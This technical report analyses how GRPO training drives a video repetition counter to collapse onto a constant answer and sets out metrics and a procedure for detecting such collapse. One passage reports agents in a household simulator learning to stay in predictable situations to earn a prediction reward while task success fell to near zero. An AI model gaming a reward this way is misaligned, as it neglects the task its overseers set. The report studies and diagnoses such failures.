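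In one of the paper's examples, the outcomes have a variance of 2. The ideal forecast has an average squared error of 1 and a discrimination of 1, so its predictions have half the variance of the outcomes. Always predicting the mean gives an average squared error of 2 and a discrimination of 0. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and vary less than the outcomes, but only the ideal forecast contains information about individual cases.

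Calibration tests can therefore make a nearly constant forecast look better than it is. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared three ways of forecasting large daily losses on a stock-index future. The simplest used only the past 250 trading days and reacted slowly to new events. It was the only one to pass a standard calibration test, but it had the worst overall score and less than a third of the best method's discrimination.

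A model that discriminates poorly between inputs may have collapsed, or the inputs may contain little that it can use. The two cases differ in whether the model could have told the inputs apart. In the counting study it could, at least partly, because the same model trained with the same reward later gave answers that followed the labels, so answering "10" for 99% of clips was not just a sensible response to uncertainty.

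For some clips, though, a central answer may have been the best choice. If the movements in an OVR-Kinetics clip were too fast for the model to separate, and nothing else in the clip indicated the count, the model would get the highest expected reward by giving the best constant answer for clips of that kind.

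## How does comparing answers within a group push a policy toward a constant?

Always answering 10 on the counting clips would earn an average reward of 0.651, but GRPO does not reinforce an answer for having a high average across videos. It subtracts the group's mean reward, so it reinforces an answer only when that answer earns more than the mean for the same video. A constant answer can therefore spread only if it scores above the mean on some videos and the resulting updates also make it more likely on the rest.

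### A default answer that all prompts share

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, give a simple model of how training on separate prompts can shift one common answer. At the point where the language model writes its final answer, each possible answer k has a score,

ℓ_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k,

where h(x) is the network's internal state for input x. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. The first term depends on the input, but b_k is the same for all inputs, so raising it makes answer k more likely everywhere. Together, the b values act as the model's default: they determine its answers when the internal state contains nothing useful about the input.

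Leaving aside clipping and any drift penalty, one group changes the default by

Δb_k ∝ (1/G) × (total advantage of the group's answers that equal k).

Every prompt in a batch makes such a change to the same b_k, and the changes add up.

Ye and colleagues used this model to explain collapse under a different kind of reward, majority voting, which needs no labels. An answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise. Unless the group is unanimous, the most common answer has a positive advantage, so its b value rises. It then becomes the most common answer in more groups, including groups for other prompts. Ye and colleagues prove that a policy giving one answer to everything is a stable end point of this process, provided any drift penalty is too weak to dominate.

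*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) contains a formula for the strength of this feedback under a similar reward, in which each answer earns the share of the group's other answers that agree with it. Before normalisation, an answer with probability p_i has an average advantage of

((G − 2) / G) × (p_i − Σ p_j²).

If each group has four samples and the three possible answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squared probabilities sum to 0.38. The average advantages are then +0.06, −0.04 and −0.09, so the most likely answer becomes more likely relative to both others, whether or not it is correct.

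Ye and colleagues saw the predicted collapse when they trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems with groups of eight answers. Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply, while the number of different final answers in a batch shrank. Eventually the model gave the same answer to whole batches of unrelated problems. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, did not collapse immediately but still deteriorated late in training.

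A reward based on true labels removes the first step of this feedback, because an answer is no longer rewarded just for being common. In the same experiments, training with an exact-match reward for the true answer remained stable despite using the same normalisation and shared parameters, so those two features are not enough to cause collapse. However, the correct answers to mathematics problems vary widely, so under exact match one answer can outscore the others in its group only on the few problems where it is right, whereas under a smooth reward 10 can do so on many videos without being right about any of them.

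Real networks also share much more than a list of default scores. In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) study semantic coupling, the effect of an update for one prompt on the answers to related prompts. When they trained a model only on the class "Persian", its accuracy on the class "Siamese" fell, and it fell faster when the two were more strongly coupled. Prompts that pair videos of people exercising with nearly the same question are probably strongly coupled.

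### Each prompt casts one vote

The derivation below applies the shared-default model to smooth numeric rewards and is not taken from any of these papers. It assumes that the policy's answers do not yet depend on the video, each group contains at most two different answers, every prompt has equal weight, and the steps are small enough that clipping does not matter.

Suppose the model usually answers 7 and occasionally 10, so a typical group is {7, 7, 7, 10}. The table shows how the single 10 scores on each of the five labels used earlier to compare best constants.

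| Label | Reward for 7 | Reward for 10 | Difference | Normalised advantage of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.50 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.57 | −0.43 | −1.73 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.30 | +1.73 |
| 24 | 0.29 | 0.42 | +0.125 | +1.73 |
| 24 | 0.29 | 0.42 | +0.125 | +1.73 |
| Total | | | −0.38 | +1.73 |

The reward for answering 10 is 0.5 lower than the reward for answering 7 when the label is 6, and 0.125 higher when the label is 24. The first difference is four times as large, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the two advantages the same size, and their effects on the default cancel.

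This happens in any group with two different answers. If k of the G answers are the higher number, and the rewards differ by d, the standard deviation is d × √(k(G − k)) / G. The total advantage of the higher number is then √(k(G − k)), with a plus sign if it earned more and a minus sign if it earned less. The size of the difference, d, has dropped out. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which turns ±1.73 into ±1.5 for groups of four but changes nothing else here.)

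Each prompt therefore pushes the policy with equal weight toward whichever answer earned more, which under these rewards is the one nearer the label. Three of the five labels are nearer to 10 and two are nearer to 7, so normalised training shifts the default from 7 toward 10, even though 7 is the best constant under the linear percentage reward.

If the two answers are neighbours, such as 9 and 10, all labels up to 9 favour 9 and all labels from 10 upward favour 10. The default moves up as long as more than half the labels lie above it, and down as long as more than half lie below it, so it settles at the median. This is the same result as the median voter theorem. The slope of the reward does not affect where the default settles. The best constant under squared error is the mean, but squared error ranks two answers in the same order as absolute error, so with normalisation and two-answer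 groups it also leads to the median.

Without division by the standard deviation, the size of the reward differences matters. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that if GRPO only subtracts the mean, the average advantage it assigns is (G − 1)/G times the true advantage. Under the shared-default model, an answer therefore gains probability if its average reward over all labels exceeds the policy's average, and training moves toward the best constant. The "Difference" column has a negative total, so unnormalised training would favour 7.

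When a group contains three or four different answers, their spacing affects their advantages, so the comparison is no longer a simple vote. Normalisation still cancels the linear percentage reward's division by the label, except where the reward reaches its floor of 0. Low labels therefore lose the extra influence that makes the weighted median the best constant.

The same comparisons can also teach the model to distinguish videos. Each group changes w_k, the input-dependent part of the score, in proportion to the same total advantage multiplied by h(x). For the videos labelled 6 and 24, the changes to the default cancel, but the changes to w for the answer 10 leave a remainder proportional to h(24-repetition video) − h(6-repetition video). If these internal states differ, 10 becomes more likely for the 24-repetition video and less likely for the 6-repetition video. The remainder is tiny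 when the states are almost the same, so training mostly moves the default. On this account, the pull toward a constant is most dangerous when the model cannot yet extract the count, as with clips whose movements are too fast for the frame rate.

### Why 10 and not 12?

The voting argument does not predict the answer on which the video counter collapsed. In the label counts that Li and colleagues published for their 968 training clips, the median is 12, assuming no unlisted label is more common than the least common listed one. The reward's floor raises the prediction slightly. Both 12 and 13 earn 0 on the 94 clips labelled 6, so those clips don't affect the comparison, and more of the remaining clips reward 13 above 12 than the reverse.

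By the same counts, an answer of 10 would lose to 11 by roughly 600 clips to 365, and to 12 by roughly 525 to 365, with the clips labelled 11 tied. It would also lose to 13 and 14, but it would beat every answer below 10 and every answer of 15 or more.

The direction in which the default moves therefore depends on the answers the model already tends to sample. If its usual answer is 10 and its other answers are mostly numbers such as 5, 8, 15 or 20, then 10 scores best in most comparisons and becomes more common. If it often answers 11 to 14, the default should move up. This explanation is plausible but untested. The untrained model leaned toward 10, which fits the first case, but the published tables do not show how often it gave 11 to 14.

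The model's initial answer probabilities also matter because an answer can win a comparison only if it is sampled. If the model answers 12 with probability 0.01, only about 4% of groups of four contain a 12, so the probability of that answer grows slowly even if it wins most of its comparisons. Fan and colleagues analyse a related effect with right-or-wrong rewards, where a prompt can have several correct answers. If the sampled correct answers were already more probable than the sampled incorrect ones, the update lowers the probability of every unsampled answer, including correct ones.

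They also argue that normalisation slows this process, because the factor p(1 − p)/σ approaches 0 when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. Here p is the share of correct answers and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. But the slowing comes from subtracting the mean, and dividing by σ partly undoes it. Since σ equals √(p(1 − p)), the factor is √(p(1 − p)) with the division and p(1 − p), which is smaller, without it. With one correct answer in four, these values are 0.43 and 0.19.

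### How full collapse sustains itself

A model that answers "10" with probability 0.99 gets no learning signal from about 96% of its groups of four, because all four answers are the same. At a probability of 1, no group gives a signal, and the model cannot leave that state through training without an outside change, such as a drift penalty or a different way of sampling.

When a policy has nearly collapsed, the effect of further training depends on the reward. Under majority voting, an answer that differs from the rest of its group always gets a lower reward, so training pushes the policy back toward full collapse. With true labels, that answer gets a higher reward whenever it is nearer the label, so a nearly collapsed counting policy can slowly escape, as the run with the linear percentage reward apparently did. If the policy's rare other answers tend to be high for long sets and low for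 short ones, they get higher rewards on both, and the input-dependent part of the score grows.

Normalisation gives those last mixed groups full-sized advantages. For a video of 100 repetitions, the answers 10, 10, 10 and 11 earn rewards of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, and the 11 gets an advantage of +1.73. This can help a policy escape a constant answer, since a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one, but it can also magnify errors. Wang and colleagues show in their study of AI agents that the minimum error in a prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. In counting, a clip with a wrong label would have as much weight as a clear one.

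Ye and colleagues explain why a drift penalty may do little to prevent collapse. The penalty adds up the changes over all tokens, but the final answer is only a few tokens long. A model can change its answers completely with only a small penalty, whereas changing all of its reasoning would bring a much larger one. In their majority-voting runs, which had a weak penalty (β = 0.005), the divergence from the original model rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning. For the video counter, a penalty would have another weakness, because it would hold the model close to a version that already favoured 10.

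Ye and colleagues prevented collapse by blocking the update on the answer tokens, so that the reward could change only the reasoning and the formatting. Training also stayed stable when they let through a quarter of the usual update on those tokens, but it deteriorated slowly with half and collapsed quickly with three quarters. They tested this only with rewards based on agreement. In a counting model, blocking the update on the answer tokens would stop training from directly raising the probability of the token "10", but training could still reinforce reasoning that always ends in 10.

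### What experiments on normalisation found

Three studies compared GRPO with and without dividing by the standard deviation. None trained a model on ordinary numeric labels, but each shows an effect of the division that is relevant to the voting argument.

Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, so stating the true probability earns the highest expected reward. In a simulation, they divided 10,000 questions into 20 categories, each with its own random event rate, and used a minimal model that could answer any probability from 0.01 to 0.99. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, on real data from gene-editing experiments to predict whether disabling a given gene would strongly affect a cell, with four answers per question.

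| Measure | Simulation, with division | Simulation, without | Gene data, with division | Gene data, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. In the simulation, the normalised version gave the lowest available probability for every category with a rate below 0.5 and the highest for every category with a rate above 0.5. The problem did not show up in accuracy, which depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls.

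The researchers attribute the effect to rewards within a group varying more under one outcome than the other. When most predictions are above 0.5, the rewards vary more if the event doesn't happen, so dividing by their spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. The distortion grows as the predictions become more extreme.

The voting argument gives the same result. Suppose the true rate is 0.8 and the answers are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The 0.9 earns 0.12 more than the others if the event happens and 0.69 less if it does not. On average it earns 0.04 less, so training should move away from it. After the division, however, it gets +1.73 in 80% of cases and −1.73 in 20%, an average of +1.04, and training moves toward it. With outcomes coded as 0 and 1, the median outcome is 1 for any rate above 0.5, and the simulated model went as close to 1 as it could. That result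 is the best available evidence for the voting argument, although the groups in the experiment could contain more than two different answers.

The simulated model's answers gathered on two extreme values, but this is still not label collapse, because the value it gave depended on the category. The distortion arose separately for each category, from random outcomes, and did not require a default answer shared between questions.

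In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. They show that, with large groups, normalised training pushes the forecast toward a distorted set of probabilities. Each target probability is the true probability divided by the spread of rewards for that outcome, rescaled so that the targets add up to 1. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spreads are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the targets are 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. This forecast is overconfident, but other spreads could flatten it or shift it toward an unlikely outcome.

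They tested this by training GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search news articles and forecast real events. They used two rewards, the Brier score (a squared error on probabilities) and the logarithmic score, and trained with and without the division under each. Under both rewards, the division made the forecasts progressively worse on both scores but did not significantly change how often the top-ranked outcome was right. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than to the model's ability to distinguish between events. A policy that has collapsed onto the mean label shows the opposite pattern, with perfect calibration and no ability to distinguish between inputs.

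The third study, Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), comes closer to full collapse. Wang trained language-model agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household with tasks carried out through text commands. Completing a task earned 10 points, and Wang added a small reward at each step, with a weight of 0.1, for improvement in predicting the next observation. All eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual normalisation throughout collapsed. In the household runs, the agents learned to stay in situations they could predict, so prediction accuracy reached 100% and task success fell to zero or close to it.

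The division turned a tiny reward into a dominant one. When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them, and most of the remaining variation comes from the prediction reward. Its weight then cancels, just as the size of the reward difference cancels in the voting argument. Wang varied the weight tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, and the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9. (They could exceed 1.5 because the software normalised over all the steps of four attempts together, up to 200 values.)

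| Training of the four-billion-parameter agent | Task success |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward, with division | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, with division | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, without division | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, without division | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, with division, all-failed groups dropped | 39.6% |

The three highest figures differ by no more than the noise in these tests, so the prediction reward brought no measurable benefit even when it did no harm. Removing the division prevented collapse, but it did not restore a run that had already collapsed. When Wang removed it 70 steps after a collapse, task success was still zero at all 11 later checks. In another run, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random rewards of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent did not collapse completely. Amplified variation is therefore harmful in itself,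 but complete collapse occurred only with a reward that the agent could influence.

The amplified reward in Wang's experiments measured something other than success. A numeric reward based on the label measures performance on the task, so even a tiny difference between two wrong counts favours the better one. The study shows that normalisation can drive a policy into a state from which it does not recover, but it does not show that this would happen with a single reward for accuracy.

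### Would removing the division prevent a constant answer?

The case for removing the division is strong for probability forecasts. For counting, if the voting argument holds, removing it would change which constant the policy moves toward, but the policy would still move toward one. On the 968 clips, normalised training should pull the default answer toward 12 or 13. Unnormalised training should pull it toward the best constant, which is almost certainly 10, the answer Li and colleagues wanted to avoid. That pull would be weak, since always answering 11 scores only about 0.01 less.

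Removing the division would also weaken the signal from long sets. Percentage error gives extra weight to low labels, and the division largely evens this out. Without it, the videos on which 10 is most clearly wrong would contribute least to training. Li and colleagues did not try this variant, so its effect on the video counter is unknown.

Results from other tasks are mixed. In one test in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a learned model of human preferences scored the answers. Such scores are continuous and noisy, and removing the division by the group's standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of the output. Removing it made little difference when rewards were rare but reliable. A counting reward with correct labels is continuous but reliable, so this argument for removal applies mainly where labels are wrong or the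 video does not show enough to count.

*GDPO* (2026) reports a serious failure without the division. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, it used the correct format 76% of the time with the division and never without it, while average accuracy was almost the same (30.2% and 29.3%). A counting model usually has to put its answer in a fixed format too. If training rewards the format separately, removing the division could change the balance between that reward and the one for the count.

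### When a poor answer beats worse ones

GRPO can also make a constant answer more likely on videos where it is badly wrong. If a video shows 30 repetitions and the answers are 10, 3, 4 and 60, the 10 gets a reward of 0.33 and the others get 0.10, 0.13 and 0. GRPO then makes 10 more likely, although it is off by 20. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic flaw in comparing answers only with their own group.

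In one experiment, a model was trained to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct, with rewards of 1, 0.5, −1 and −2 depending on how clearly its ratings favoured the right one. In one example, the model preferred the wrong solution and earned −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so this failed answer got an advantage of +0.125 (before any normalisation). In one batch from early in training, 18% of all answers were failures with a positive advantage.

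One proposed remedy is to subtract the higher of the group's mean and a fixed threshold for acceptable answers, so that an answer below the threshold can never have a positive advantage. Models trained this way did slightly worse than models trained with GRPO on the kind of problem they had trained on. The model trained on code averaged 65.5% on code, against 67.1% with GRPO, but 61.7% on mathematics, against 60.2%. The model trained on mathematics lost 1.5 points on mathematics and gained only 0.2 on code, so the evidence for better generalisation comes mostly from the model trained on code.

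Garg and colleagues did not test the method on numeric labels, but a calculation shows how it would affect a policy that answers "10" 99% of the time and "14" otherwise. For a video of 30 repetitions and a threshold of 0.8, four answers of 10 would each get 0.33 − 0.8 = −0.47, so a group of identical answers would now produce an update. This works only without dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is 0 when all the answers are the same. But in a group of three 10s and one 14, the 14 would get −0.33, and the update would make it less likely even though it is the better answer.

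On average, the many faint pushes away from 10 outweigh the rarer and stronger pushes against 14, so 14 still gains. When every group falls below the threshold, the method subtracts a fixed number for each prompt, which does not change the average direction of a policy-gradient update. For videos far from 10, the threshold would therefore push the policy in the same average direction as GRPO without the division, but less steadily. The threshold could make a difference on videos where only some groups pass it, by favouring answers that are close to the label over answers that are merely closer than the rest.

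## Which measurements reveal a degenerate policy?

A training log for a counting model usually shows the average reward, and often exact match and average error. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a constant answer would score. Li and colleagues include two constant answers in their PushupBench results. The table compares these with four of the models that the team tested as released.

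| Answers from | Exact match | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 9.9% | 8.5 | −0.21 |
| Always 17 | 2.9% | 9.2 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 8.9% | 8.2 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 9.9% | 9.1 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 10.9% | 7.6 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 7.7 | 0.49 |

Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking is no better than always answering 10 on exact match and average error, although its R² of 0.35 shows that its answers follow the labels. Ten is close to the count in many clips but very far from it in a few long sets. One miss of 20 repetitions adds as much to average error as twenty misses of one, but R² squares each error, so the long sets strongly affect it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost identical exact match and average error but very different R².

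Exact match is also noisy. With 446 clips, a true rate of 9.9% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so 8.9% and 10.9% are both within one standard error of the constant's rate.

Training reward is the least informative of the three measurements because it can rise as the policy drifts toward a constant answer. A model that always answers 10 on the 968 training clips gets a reward of 0.651. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A reward that levels off is also ambiguous because, according to *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026), the policy may have converged or its groups may have stopped producing advantages.

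### Reward gained above the best constant

A skill score puts the reward on a scale where the best constant gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1:

skill = (average reward − best constant's reward) / (highest possible reward − best constant's reward).

On the 968 clips, raising the average reward from 0.40 to 0.65 brings the skill only to about 0, even though it looks like good progress. A reward of 0.70 corresponds to a skill of 0.14.

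A skill clearly above 0 on clips the model has not trained on shows that its answers depend on the input, because a model that ignores its input cannot beat the best constant answer on average. However, a model can use its input and still have a skill below 0. For example, a model that counts every squat twice earns nothing under the linear percentage reward, so its skill is far below 0, even though halving its answers would give the true count.

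Each reward has its own skill score. For squared error it is R², because the mean is the best constant answer. The final model in the PushupBench study has an R² of 0.38. Its average error is 33% lower than always answering 10 would give, but its skill on exact match is only 0.05. Most of its improvement therefore came from answers that were closer to the label but still not exact.

### Agreement between answers and labels

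The next table again uses the five videos labelled 6, 7, 10, 24 and 24. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the answers across videos divided by the standard deviation of the labels. The last row gives long-run values for a model that draws its answers at random from the labels.

| Answers | R² | Pearson correlation | CCC | Commonest answer | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | −0.27 | undefined | 0 | 100% | 0 |
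| 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.06 |
| 6.5, 6.5, 19.3, 19.3, 19.3 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.78 |
| 12, 14, 20, 48, 48 | −3.07 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 40% | 2.00 |
| Random draws | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 1.00 |

R² is 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ŷ is the answer, y the label and ȳ the mean label. A standard identity splits it into three parts:

R² = r² − (bias / s_y)² − (s_ŷ / s_y − r)².

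Here r is the Pearson correlation between answers and labels (taken as 0 when the answer is constant), bias is the mean answer minus the mean label, and s_ŷ and s_y are the standard deviations of the answers and labels. When the answer is constant, only the bias term remains, so R² is 0 if the answer equals the mean label and negative otherwise.

A policy that always gives the same answer can never have a positive R², so a value of zero or below is a good warning sign. But a negative R² doesn't prove that a policy is constant, since the model that counts every repetition twice has a much worse R² than the one that always answers 10. GPT-5's R² of 0.01 also doesn't mean that it gave the same answer for every clip, because a few very large errors could have pulled R² down to near zero despite a real correlation.

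Li and colleagues also exclude every answer that is off by more than 50 when they calculate R² and average error, so that a few garbled answers do not dominate the results. The rule is reasonable, but it favours models that always give the same answer. If a model always answers 10, the rule drops any clip with more than 60 repetitions, which is where that answer is worst. Two models' R² values may also come from different sets of clips. Anyone using such a rule should report how many answers it removes.

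The Pearson correlation is the covariance of answers and labels divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the answer is constant, this is 0/0, and software may return an error, a blank or a zero. A dashboard can therefore lose its reading just when the policy collapses. Worse, the correlation ignores scale, so a model that answers 10 for short sets and 11 for long ones gets 0.99. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the answers, has the same two faults and gives that model 0.89.

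The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) corrects for this:

CCC = 2 Cov(ŷ, y) / (Var(ŷ) + Var(y) + bias²).

It is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for any constant answer, and negative if the answers fall as the labels rise. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) uses it to score AI agents' measurements of other models, partly because it penalises errors in level and scale as well as in order.

Tchuindjo and Khattab (2025), in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, use a real case of collapse to argue for CCC. They trained NeoBERT, a small text model, to predict how far into a mathematical solution the first error comes. Its predictions bunched in a narrow range, even though its training loss included CCC. They compared it with GPT-5, which they gave a detailed prompt and no training. NeoBERT's squared error, divided by the variance of the labels, looks only modestly worse than GPT-5's (1.01 against 0.81),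 but its CCC was 0.01 against GPT-5's 0.69.

The paper's conclusion that squared error hides collapse is only partly right. NeoBERT's normalised error of 1.01 is equivalent to an R² of −0.01, about what predicting the mean label every time would get, so squared error does reveal its collapse. But it hides how much better GPT-5 was. When weaker language models replaced GPT-5, squared error even ranked the collapsed model first.

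CCC is also biased towards exaggerated answers. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026), a review, describes a result that the predictor with the highest CCC has the same variance as the labels. An uncertain model can therefore raise its CCC by spreading its answers further apart. In the third row of the table, stretching the answers from 6.5 and 19.3 to about 4.3 and 20.8 raises CCC from 0.75 to 0.78 but also raises the average squared error from 26.2 to 29.6.

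Both correlation and CCC need a large sample. *B2P-Corr* (2026) finds that when they are calculated on small batches during training, their gradients have a bias that shrinks only in inverse proportion to batch size. The averages in their formulas are unstable in small batches, so it is safer to calculate either score once over a whole evaluation set than to average it over batches.

### How varied the answers are

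The simplest check is the share of responses that give the most common answer, which makes a 99% collapse obvious. Li and colleagues tracked only the answer "10", but tracking whichever answer is most common is better because a policy may settle on an unexpected number. The natural comparison is that answer's share of the labels. For example, a perfect counter would answer "10" for 10.6% of the 968 training clips.

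The share of the most common answer depends on how the model produces its answers. If 10 has a probability of 40% on every clip and no other number is more likely, sampling gives "10" 40% of the time. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, could give it every time. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding for the benchmark, so a share from that evaluation is not comparable with one from training samples. The measure also misses a policy that picks 9, 10 or 11 at random, because its most common answer has a share of only about a third.

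The spread ratio catches that case, provided it measures differences between inputs. With several sampled answers per video, the spread across all answers mixes variation between videos with random variation within each one. The part between videos is approximately

variance of the group means − (average variance within a group) / G,

where G is the group size and each variance within a group uses G − 1 as its divisor.

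A low spread ratio may still be justified, because an uncertain model should shrink its answers toward the centre. Comparing the ratio with the correlation helps to check this. The identity for R² implies that the two are equal when the answers are the best available under squared error, as in the third row of the table, where both are 0.78. In the second row the ratio is 0.06 and the correlation is 0.99, so the answers are compressed far more than the model's uncertainty can justify. The comparison doesn't work for a policy that always gives the same answer, because its correlation is undefined.

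### Errors on common and rare labels

An average over clips gives most weight to common labels, which are usually the ones a constant answer matches. Splitting the results by label frequency removes this advantage. A model that always answers 10 has an exact match of 100% for the label 10 and 0% for every other label, and its average signed error runs from +4 at a label of 6 to −20 at a label of 30. Averaging exact match equally over labels limits any constant answer to a score of at most 1 divided by the number of different labels.

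Grouping accuracy by repetition count can hide a degenerate policy. In their early training run, Li and colleagues interpreted the drop in accuracy from clips with 6 to 10 repetitions to clips with 11 to 15 as a failure to count beyond about ten. But the lower group includes clips with 10 repetitions, so a habit of answering "10" would produce the same drop. Reporting accuracy on those clips separately from clips with 6 to 9 repetitions would show how much of the group's accuracy came from counting.

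A model can overestimate rare low labels and underestimate rare high ones without having collapsed, because justified shrinkage toward the mean produces the same pattern. Splitting the error by label frequency is most useful for comparing two checkpoints. If the later checkpoint has lower error on common labels but higher error on rare ones, training is probably moving the model toward a default answer.

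### Do the answers depend on the input?

Agreement scores reflect both whether answers follow the input and whether they are right. In their work on AI agents, Wang and colleagues measure the first without using labels. They calculate how probable the reasoning a model wrote for one prompt would be under every prompt in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of reasoning texts that are most probable under their own prompt. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores its prompt scores about 1.56%, or 1 in 64. A second version takes each text's log-probability per token under its own prompt, subtracts the same quantity under an even mixture of all the prompts, and averages the differences over all texts. It approaches 0 when the reasoning is equally likely under any prompt.

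Both versions estimate mutual information, and in the runs the estimate fell well before task success did. Across runs with different training settings, the best variant of the estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. The correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14, so more varied reasoning was associated with slightly lower success. Some runs kept almost perfect formatting while mutual information was low, so correct formatting was not a substitute for measuring it.

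A correlation of 0.39 is useful but modest, and one of the paper's experiments shows the opposite pattern. When training used only the best and worst attempts at each puzzle, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual-information estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

A counting model's final numbers need to be tested separately from its reasoning, because retrieval can be perfect even when every final answer is 10. Mutual information is easy to calculate for these numbers as the entropy of all the answers minus the average entropy within each group.

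Small groups inflate this estimate of mutual information. Suppose a model picks 9, 10 or 11 at random for every video. The true mutual information is 0, but the calculation gives about 0.46 bits on average with four samples per prompt, because so few samples usually understate how much the answers vary. Repeating the calculation with the answers shuffled among the groups shows how much of the result is an artefact. Even when the answers do depend on the video, they may depend on the wrong feature of it, as with the early model that answered with half the number of frames.

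### Do the groups still give a learning signal?

Another family of measures concerns the training signal. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, define the Advantage Collapse Rate as

(number of groups whose reward standard deviation is below τ) / (number of groups),

with τ typically 10⁻⁶. In other words, it is the share of zero-variance groups. Under ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems, it ranged from 28% to 45% across six models.

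They then compared 245 training set-ups, combining five model sizes, seven levels of difficulty and seven group sizes. The average rate over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy and accounted for 62% of its variance. On their fitted line, accuracy is about nine points lower at a rate of 50% than at 20%. Some of this relationship must come from model size and difficulty, which affect accuracy directly.

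A low rate did not guarantee a good result either. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the rate from 46% to 8%, but accuracy peaked between 0.3 and 0.5. All of these experiments used right-or-wrong rewards.

With numeric rewards, the rate of zero-variance groups can mislead in both directions. The model that answers 9, 10 or 11 at random produces such a group only about 4% of the time on clips not labelled 10, so its rate looks excellent even though it ignores the video. If the label is 10 and the answers are 8, 12, 8 and 12, all four receive a reward of 0.8, and the group counts as collapsed even though the answers vary.

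A zero-variance group can also mean that the model has mastered the input. He and colleagues found that for one model, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. The rate of zero-variance groups was high for both very hard and very easy problems. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone apps, low-variance groups after training were concentrated near an average reward of 1.

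The rewards and answers in zero-variance groups can distinguish mastery from collapse, which the rate of such groups alone cannot. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) does part of this by sorting zero-variance groups by score. A model that has mastered counting the clips gets rewards near 1 in these groups, and its repeated answer changes from clip to clip. A model that always answers 10 on the 968 clips gets an average reward of 0.651, and only 10.6% of its groups earn a full 1.

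For the same reason, falling variation among answers to one input is not alarming by itself. Ghosh and colleagues trained three models on school mathematics with groups of 4 and 16, and entropy fell in every run. They suggest that a fall after the reward has levelled off is comparatively harmless, but an earlier one may mean that the model has narrowed its answers before it has finished learning. They also treat a growing share of zero-variance groups as a sign of concentration, though with right-or-wrong rewards some of that growth could come from problems the model now always solves. In a numeric task, it is more informative to check whether the variation between inputs also falls.

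### A checking procedure for a training run

Two parts of this procedure come from published practice. Li and colleagues tracked R² and the share of "10" answers during training, and Verma advises checking the answer-extraction program when rewards are zero. The other steps, and their order, are this report's recommendations.

1. Before training, calculate the average reward of every plausible constant answer, on both the training and the evaluation labels. This needs no model and gives the zero point for the skill score.
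2. Run the untrained model on the evaluation set. Record its skill, R², spread ratio and commonest answer, and count the answers that the program failed to extract. If the commonest answer is already close to the best constant, the risk of collapse is higher.
3. Repeat these measurements at regular intervals during training, with the same decoding method each time. A rising reward with skill at or below 0, a growing share for one answer and a shrinking spread between inputs together call for a pause.
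4. Look inside the zero-variance groups. List their rewards and repeated answers to separate mastery from collapse.
5. Pair the recorded answers with the labels of other, randomly chosen clips and calculate the reward again. This costs nothing, since it needs no new answers. For a policy that always answers 10, the reward does not change. For a model that answers 6, 6, 24, 24 and 24 to the five videos, it falls from 0.77 to 0.48 on average.
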